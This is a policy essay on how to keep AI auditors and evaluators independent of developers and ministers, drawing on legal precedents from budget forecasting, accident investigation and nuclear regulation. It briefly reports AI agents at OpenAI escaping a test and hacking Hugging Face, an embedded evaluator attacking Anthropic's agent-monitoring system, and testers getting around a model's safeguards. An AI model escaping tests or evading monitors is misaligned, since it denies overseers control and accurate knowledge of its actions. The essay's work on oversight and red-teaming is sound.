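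A licence is evidence that an organisation is qualified, but Gujarat's approved auditors show that approval alone doesn't stop an auditor from wanting to please whoever hires it. A licence can also add pressure from government, because officials who can withdraw an IVO's licence can threaten to end its business after an unwelcome report. Licensed organisations would therefore need some of the protections that courts have given office-holders, including a closed list of grounds for withdrawing a licence and a quick appeal to a judge.

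Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect firms that audit listed companies. Such an overseer could compare one auditor's files across several clients and notice if the auditor was always most lenient with the largest, which no single client or reader could do. The government would have the final say over the overseer's standards, so the overseer would not be entirely free of politics. The Supreme Court struck down the accounting board's own protection from removal in *Free Enterprise Fund*.

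The same paper suggests four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, it relies less on the company's word and examines the whole organisation. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. For the leading developers, it recommends level 2 as a near-term goal, which would give auditors more confidential information and make them less reliant on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

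The levels would make it harder for a developer to present a brief test as a full audit. They would also show that every AI audit possible today depends to some extent on the developer's honesty. But they measure how thorough an audit is, and an auditor with excellent access can still be too friendly to the company. A published level should therefore appear with a statement of who chose the auditor, who paid, and what else the auditor sold to the company.

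### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator works in the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's, which makes it harder for the company to control what outsiders see. In March 2026 METR, a Californian research non-profit, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An outsider sending questions to a finished model could not have found them.

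A second project had more trouble with access. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how its agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised an ongoing arrangement.

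Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would see each report first and could remove sensitive information on narrow grounds, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether a redaction affected the conclusions. This requirement is better than the Illinois rule, under which the developer alone describes what it has removed, because the evaluator can tell readers that a conclusion depends on redacted information without revealing that information.

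Daily contact can weaken independence in ways that a contract doesn't prevent. An evaluator who eats lunch with the safety team for a year may come to share its assumptions, or hope for a job there. She also depends on the company for her desk, her accounts and her invitations to meetings. Charnock and colleagues compare embedding with on-site inspection in nuclear power and banking, but those inspectors usually work for the state and have a legal right to enter. An embedded AI evaluator working under a voluntary arrangement has no such right, and the company can decide not to invite her back.

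Rotating evaluators, perhaps after a year, would help with the friendships they form at the company, with an overlap so that the new evaluator can learn the systems. The evaluator's colleagues outside the company should review each report before the developer sees it. The agreement should also require the developer to give written reasons whenever it refuses access, as Charnock and colleagues recommend. The evaluator should be able to publish a list of the refusals.

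*Key Institutional Considerations* is more sceptical, warning that treating evaluators as guests of frontier companies encourages evaluation on the companies' terms and puts the needs of hospitals, employers and other users of AI second. Embedding is therefore best used alongside tests by people who have never been embedded at the company. These testers would learn less about the company's internal systems but would have less reason to give its explanations the benefit of the doubt.

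### Legal protection for evaluators

An evaluator who tries to break a model's safeguards may violate the developer's terms of use. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Even if developers rarely sue, a university researcher who has seen a colleague lose an account may choose a safer topic.

Lawmakers and developers could reduce the risk with a safe harbour, a promise that people who test in good faith and follow set rules will not face legal action or lose access for doing so. The EU code of practice has a version for outside evaluators of models already on the market. Signatories may not retaliate against them for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators avoid harming users and follow a disclosure procedure. The procedure can delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases. That should usually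 be enough time to fix a flaw, and the limit prevents companies from blocking publication indefinitely.

The Illinois act protects staff who report safety concerns, but it defines a "covered employee" as an employee responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An outside auditor would probably not qualify. The state should extend the protection to auditors, since they may be the first to see that a developer's published claims are false.

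Brundage and colleagues would limit safe harbours to auditors that follow established good practice, so that nobody escapes responsibility for real harm. This limit is sensible because an auditor that carelessly leaks a model's weights, or approves safeguards it never tested, should remain liable to the people it harms. The threat of such claims also gives auditors a reason to be strict, which partly offsets the client's influence.

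A safe harbour cannot protect an evaluator from the least visible form of retaliation, which is not being hired again. A ban on this would be almost impossible to enforce, because a developer can always find another reason to prefer someone else. The problem can only be solved by having someone other than the developer assign the work.

### Political and ideological bias

Moving auditors' income away from developers makes them more dependent on someone else, such as a government or a donor. Donors can have mixed interests too. The Decoder reports that AVERI, an institute Miles Brundage founded to promote independent AI audits, raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Brundage says these employees want more accountability, but some may also own shares in their employer that would lose value after a damaging audit of the company or gain value after one of a rival.

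Governments can put political pressure on auditors through licences, public contracts or the choice of auditor. Under the White House Accord, the companies will report their progress to an administration that promotes American AI and has strong views about individual developers. An auditor that hopes for federal work could feel pressure to be lenient with one company and harsh with another, even if its fees created no conflict of interest.

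An auditor's own convictions are harder to regulate. Critics distrust some auditors for their ties to effective altruism, but others may be too relaxed about the risks because they come from the industry or dislike regulation. *Key Institutional Considerations* offers a useful division of labour, in which lawmakers decide which systems need an independent check and which risks justify intervention, and the auditor tests whether a system meets the criteria. Under this arrangement, an auditor who thinks all advanced AI should stop has no power to fail a model just for being advanced.

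An auditor's beliefs can still affect the design of a test or the tone of a summary, so it should publish its test plan before it sees the results. If the details would help attackers, it can give a sealed copy to the overseer instead. It should also name its large donors. Excluding everyone with a known opinion about AI risk would be a mistake because it would remove many of the people who have studied the subject longest.

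For the most serious findings, two auditors with different funders and different outlooks could test the same model and publish separate conclusions. This would cost about twice as much as using one auditor. If an auditor sceptical of AI risk and one pessimistic about it both found that a model gives substantial help with making a biological weapon, the developer could hardly blame the result on ideology. If they disagreed, comparing their test records would show whether they had measured different things or drawn different conclusions from the same result.

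## How much independence each task needs, and who checks the evaluator

An evaluator with more power doesn't always need more independence. An evaluator that publishes test results needs strong protection from ministers, because people won't trust its reports if a minister can edit them. A body that bans a model needs reliable test results too, but voters can reasonably expect someone they elected to answer for the ban.

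### Five tasks and their nearest legal standards

Research on how to test models needs the least protection. The closest European standard covers Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, whose head alone chooses its methods and decides when to publish. The comparison is loose, because EU officials use Eurostat's figures to enforce budget rules, while a paper on a new test usually has no immediate consequences. Ministers can choose which topics the state funds, provided researchers can publish disappointing results.

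Some research can be done entirely outside government. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) proposes an institute with about 14 resident scholars, a budget of about $12 million a year and an endowment that donors cannot take back. The institute would study safety policies and competition between developers, so it would not need access to their models. Wallsten accepts that full independence is impossible, because founders choose the first board and write the mandate.

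The closest case on advice to ministers is *Seaport*, in which the Court of Justice let a Northern Irish department consult its own environmental experts if they were functionally separate from its planners. But EU law required that consultation, and the public could comment on the plan. A minister usually has no duty to consult an AI institute, and if its advice is confidential, outsiders may never learn that she ignored it. The institute needs a guarantee that its findings reach her unaltered, and it should keep a dated copy that a parliamentary committee can read in private. A fixed term matters less here because ministers are entitled to advisers they trust.

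Publishing findings about a named model calls for much stronger protection. The best analogy is the rail accident investigator, which EU law requires to be independent of anyone whose interests could conflict with its task. An accident investigator usually arrives after a crash that everyone knows about, but an AI evaluator may be the only body outside the company that knows about a dangerous capability. A minister who suppresses the evaluator's report can therefore hide the danger from the public.

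The standard for judges fits this task less well, because an evaluator that only reports does not judge anyone. A bad report can still drive away the developer's customers, so the evaluator should take no instructions about individual tests, control its own publications, have a director with a fixed term, and follow conflict-of-interest rules like those in the medicines cases.

Data protection authorities are the obvious comparison for a body that can stop a release, because the EU's 1995 directive let them ban the processing of personal data. Their complete independence has an unusually firm legal basis. The 2010 ruling against Germany relied on the directive's wording. The EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights also require independent control of data protection, but contain no such requirement for AI models.

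The authorities also protect a right that the law defines in some detail, whereas no law defines how much extra risk of cyberattacks is acceptable in return for a better medical assistant. Because that is a political choice, an elected government should make it, or a legislature should write the criteria into law and leave a regulator to apply them. Either way, the testers should publish their results before the decision.

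A large fine can count as a criminal charge under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but full review by a court afterwards is enough to satisfy the article. That review is harder for AI, because a judge can recalculate a fine but cannot easily repeat a test on a model that the developer has since changed. The regulator should therefore keep complete test records and require the developer to preserve the tested version.

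| Task | What ministers may decide | What the evaluator must control |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Topics and overall funding | Methods and publication |
| Advice to ministers | The questions, and whether to follow the advice | The wording of its findings |
| Findings on a named model | Broad priorities, announced in advance | The tests, the conclusions and the publication date |
| Release | The decision itself, unless the law gives it to a regulator | The test results behind the decision |
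| Fines | Nothing in an individual case | The evidence of a breach, while a separate official sets the fine |

### The case for staying close to ministers

Access to secret intelligence is probably the best reason to keep an evaluator inside government. To judge whether a model would help a hostile state attack a power grid, testers need to know what that state's hackers can already do. Intelligence agencies share this information reluctantly, and mostly with people they have vetted and work with often.

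But a body outside a ministry can also have vetted staff and secure rooms. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the agencies' use of surveillance, sees highly secret material and has a fixed three-year term. Parliament could give an independent AI evaluator similar access. The evaluator would probably still miss some of what officials tell each other informally, which is a real drawback.

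Insiders also find it easier to influence decisions. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that only a government agency has the authority to bring companies and researchers together to agree on how to measure risk. It recommends keeping the American institute in NIST, the federal standards agency, but giving it a permanent basis in statute and nonpartisan experts.

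NIST's record gives this proposal some support. Since 2017 it has ranked facial recognition software by how accurately it identifies people of different sexes, ages and races. In November 2024, its AI institute reported that testers had used publicly known methods to get around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that an embedded body can publish bad news about a company, but they are less useful for predicting what it would do with news that embarrassed a minister.

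A law can also give an outside body influence. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster, is separate from the Treasury. An act passed in 2024 requires the government to accompany fiscally significant measures with an independent assessment by the OBR. Parliament could similarly require ministers to obtain and publish an AI evaluator's findings before they buy a frontier model for hospitals.

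Ministers can set up an internal unit in weeks, while legislation usually takes much longer. A government can start quickly and legislate afterwards, as the UK did with the OBR. It set up the office as an interim body in May 2010, the office produced forecasts for an emergency Budget that June, and its statute came into force the following April. But during the interim period the office worked from the Treasury building, and critics suspected it of publishing job forecasts early to help the Prime Minister in Parliament.

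Supporters of embedding also point out that AISI has recruited specialists whom few public bodies could hire. But those specialists were probably drawn more by pay, computing power and access to unreleased models than by AISI's place in government. Civil service pay rules can even make hiring harder. Britain moved its nuclear inspectors into a separate public corporation in 2014 partly to allow more freedom over pay. An AI institute that left its ministry would have to keep its computers and access agreements, or its best staff might not follow.

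Control by elected ministers also has advantages. Ministers can redirect an institute that studies remote scenarios while criminals misuse existing models. Wallsten warns that government research bodies are politically fragile when new and almost impossible to reform once established. That is a good reason to let ministers set priorities, but they can do so without controlling conclusions. A more fundamental objection, which Germany twice put to the Court of Justice, is that unelected experts should not exercise public power outside ministerial control at all.

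### Whether independence is democratic

In the 2010 data protection case, Germany argued that officials must obey the government because the government answers to parliament, and parliament to the voters. If ministers cannot instruct an authority, an election cannot change what it does. Germany considered ministerial control especially important for data protection authorities because they could give orders to citizens and companies, and a minister had to be able to check that the orders were lawful.

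In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice accepted the democratic principle but rejected Germany's conclusion. It held that democracy allows public authorities outside the ordinary ministerial hierarchy, and noted that Germany already had some. Parliament or the government may appoint their leaders, and the legislature can define their powers and require them to report. Courts can review whether they obey the law.

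The Court also called the absence of any parliamentary influence "inconceivable". SCL, the technology lawyers' society, responded that the judges seemed to have allowed exactly that. This criticism is a little unfair, because a parliament can use all of these controls. But appointments are infrequent, and a report to parliament usually comes after the decision, so neither gives voters much control over a particular case.

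In the 2021 energy case, Germany made a more modest argument. It accepted that the regulator should decide individual cases without instructions. But it wanted the legislature to settle questions of principle, such as those raised by the move to renewable energy, and the government to set the main calculation methods by regulation. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had to approve these regulations. Germany said this preserved a "chain of democratic legitimacy" between voters and officials.

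Giovanni Pitruzzella, the Court of Justice Advocate General in the case, replied that EU legislation had replaced national law in this chain. The elected European Parliament and the Council had already set the regulators' objectives and criteria. In his view, regulators made technical assessments within those limits and had no power to make political choices. The judges agreed, and again relied on appointment, parliamentary scrutiny and court review.

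German lawyers criticised the result. *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator*, a commentary by the law firm White & Case, describes a gap in legal protection. The Court of Justice prevents the German parliament from setting detailed rules for the regulator, while Germany's Federal High Court gives the regulator broad discretion. Clean Energy Wire's *European court strengthens independence of German network regulator* reports another law firm's warning of a "super-agency" that would largely make and apply its own law.

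In *The Independence of National Regulatory Authorities and the European Union Energy Transition*, Kaschny and Lavrijssen (2023) challenge the claim that setting network charges is purely technical. The regulator has to balance competing interests when it sets these charges, which often make up about a third of a consumer's electricity bill. Kaschny and Lavrijssen also find the EU rules much less detailed than the Court suggested.

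This criticism matters for AI because legislation gives testers even less guidance. Measuring how often a model completes a cyberattack is technical, and deciding whether the result amounts to "substantial help" for an attacker is mostly technical too. Testers should set such thresholds themselves. But deciding how much help makes a model too dangerous to sell is political, even if the answer is a number.

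Germany's objection is much weaker against an evaluator that only reports, because Germany was concerned about authorities that could give orders to citizens and companies. Ministers lose only the power to hide or change the evaluator's report. They can still disagree with it, and voters can judge them for doing so.

The U.S. Supreme Court also reasoned from accountability in *Trump v. Slaughter*, but reached the opposite conclusion about agencies with executive power. Chief Justice Roberts repeated an earlier statement that spreading power "carries with it a diffusion of accountability". He quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that an executive with several heads "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". On this view, voters can hold the President responsible for an agency only if he can dismiss its leaders.

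Part of the disagreement comes from different systems of government. Most European governments depend on a parliamentary majority, so an authority that reports to parliament answers to the same body that keeps ministers in office. An American President is elected separately from Congress, so an official who answers mainly to Congress may answer to the President's opponents.

The two approaches are closer on appointments. The Court of Justice lets parliaments choose an authority's leaders, and Roberts accepts that the Senate may refuse the President's nominees. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress may require Senate consent for inferior officers too. Congress could do so for the director of the Commerce Department's testing centre. That would make it harder to appoint a loyalist but would not protect the director afterwards.

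Roberts's argument is persuasive for release decisions, because voters should know whom to blame if the government keeps a useful medical model off the market. The argument is much weaker for test results, because a President who can suppress an unwelcome finding can withhold information voters need to judge him.

### Budget forecasters, accident investigators and nuclear regulators

The Office for Budget Responsibility's (OBR) forecasts affect how much a government can plausibly promise to spend, so ministers have an interest in optimistic ones. The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* gives the office "complete discretion" in doing its work and requires it to work objectively, transparently and impartially. The OBR says this discretion covers its methods, judgements, publications and research programme. An AI statute could copy the clause almost unchanged.

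Other rules make it easier for the OBR to use this discretion. Under the act, the Chancellor needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the chair and two other senior members. The OBR also has a right to government information that it reasonably needs, and an AI evaluator would need a similar right to information from developers. In a reply to the committee, the UK Government said that the OBR had to be independent and be seen as independent, which is close to the European courts' concern with appearances.

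In return, the OBR must work from the government's actual policies and may not consider the effects of alternatives, which helps keep it out of party politics. An AI evaluator could accept a similar limit and report what a model can do without recommending a ban. It should still be free to test different safeguards, because whether a safeguard works is a factual question.

The OBR's independence did not help in September 2022, when the government announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the office. Parliament passed the 2024 act in response. An AI evaluator would have the same problem if it could start work only when a minister asked, so its statute should let it begin tests on its own initiative.

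Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets an international standard for air accident investigations. It requires each state to have an investigation authority independent of its aviation authorities and of anyone else who could interfere. The authority has unrestricted control over its investigations. Their only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, so pilots and manufacturers have more reason to be frank.

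The annex does not require a separate agency. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport, but the law forbids it to seek or take instructions about an investigation. This arrangement would be a good model for reviewing AI incidents. It is less suitable for pre-release tests, because a developer that could lose a product launch has reason to be guarded even if the testers promise not to blame anyone.

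Nuclear regulators can close a plant, so they are a better model for a body with power over releases. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires states to give the regulator adequate authority, expertise, money and staff. States must also ensure "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. A regulator may therefore stay inside government if this separation is effective.

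Japan was a party to the convention, but its nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. The treaty alone did not change this, because no international body could force Japan to move the agency. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. Japan then replaced the agency with a new regulator outside the ministry.

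A clause separating AI testing from the promotion of AI use would still improve AI law. The European Commission's digital department and the British department that houses AISI each do both. The clause would also be compatible with *Slaughter*, since Congress could put the two jobs in different departments even if the President could dismiss the heads of both.

### Accountability that leaves the findings alone

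A minister may sometimes have good reasons to act against an evaluator's advice. Canada has a useful procedure for disagreements between its government and its central bank. The finance minister can direct monetary policy, but only after consulting the bank's governor, and only through a written directive that sets specific terms for a fixed period. The government must publish the directive. No minister has ever issued one, perhaps because doing so would make the disagreement public.

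An AI version of this override should apply only to what the government does about a model. Suppose an institute reports that a model helps unskilled users write malware. The health minister could still approve the model for hospitals, in a public notice that gives her reasons and expires after six months, but she could not change the institute's report. If she could change its findings, she would have a power of instruction, and the German prosecutor cases suggest that such a power undermines independence even when the instructions are in writing.

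Evaluators should also have to explain their reasoning. The 2011 budget act requires each OBR report to explain the main assumptions and risks the office considered. An AI evaluator should state which version of a model it tested, how long it had for testing and which important tests it could not run. Critics could then challenge the reasoning without asking a minister to change the conclusion.

The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Annual report and accounts 2011-12* (2012) describes another check. Each year, the office's non-executive members must assess how far it has worked with complete discretion and kept to its principles of impartiality, objectivity and transparency. This covers both outside pressure and bias within the office. Because the members are part of the organisation, they cannot fully replace an outside review, but a director could report improper pressure to them early.

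Peer review can cover several years of an evaluator's work. British law requires an outside review of the OBR at least every five years. Kevin Page, Canada's former parliamentary budget officer, led the first in 2014. Under the nuclear convention, governments report on their own safety systems and question one another at regular meetings, though these reviews did not correct Japan's arrangements before Fukushima. Reviewers who expect to be reviewed in turn may be lenient. Foreign AI institutes have the skills to review AISI, but they may share its assumptions, so a review panel should include people from other safety fields.

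A second evaluator can check an important report before people rely on it. The National Audit Office's *Examination of the forecasts prepared by the interim Office for Budget Responsibility* (2010) appeared on the day of the emergency Budget for which the office had made the forecasts. A second evaluator could check an AI evaluator's records just as quickly for scoring errors and unsupported conclusions. A full second round of tests costs much more and may be worth it mainly when the result could stop a release.

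The tested company also needs protection from the evaluator's mistakes. Under EU energy law, companies can challenge a regulator's decision before an independent body. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-718/18 / Judgment* (2021) reproduces the passage in which the Court linked this requirement to the right to effective judicial protection. But a test report may not count as a decision, and then the company may have nothing to appeal.

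Annex 13 offers a simpler remedy. Investigators send a draft report to the states most closely involved, which normally have 60 days to comment. They must then amend the report or, if the commenting state wishes, attach its comments. Sixty days would often be too long for an AI evaluation, because the model might already be on sale by then. Five working days should usually be enough for a developer to correct factual errors and write a short reply. The evaluator would keep control of the conclusions.

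An evaluator's director should still answer for how the organisation is run. In November 2025, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility accidentally published its Budget forecast online before the Chancellor's speech. Its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned a few days later over the security failure, not the forecast. A director whose carelessness lets a model's weights leak should expect similar consequences. But the statute should define what counts as a serious failure and require someone other than the minister to investigate it. Otherwise, a minister could use a minor lapse to remove a director whose report she disliked.
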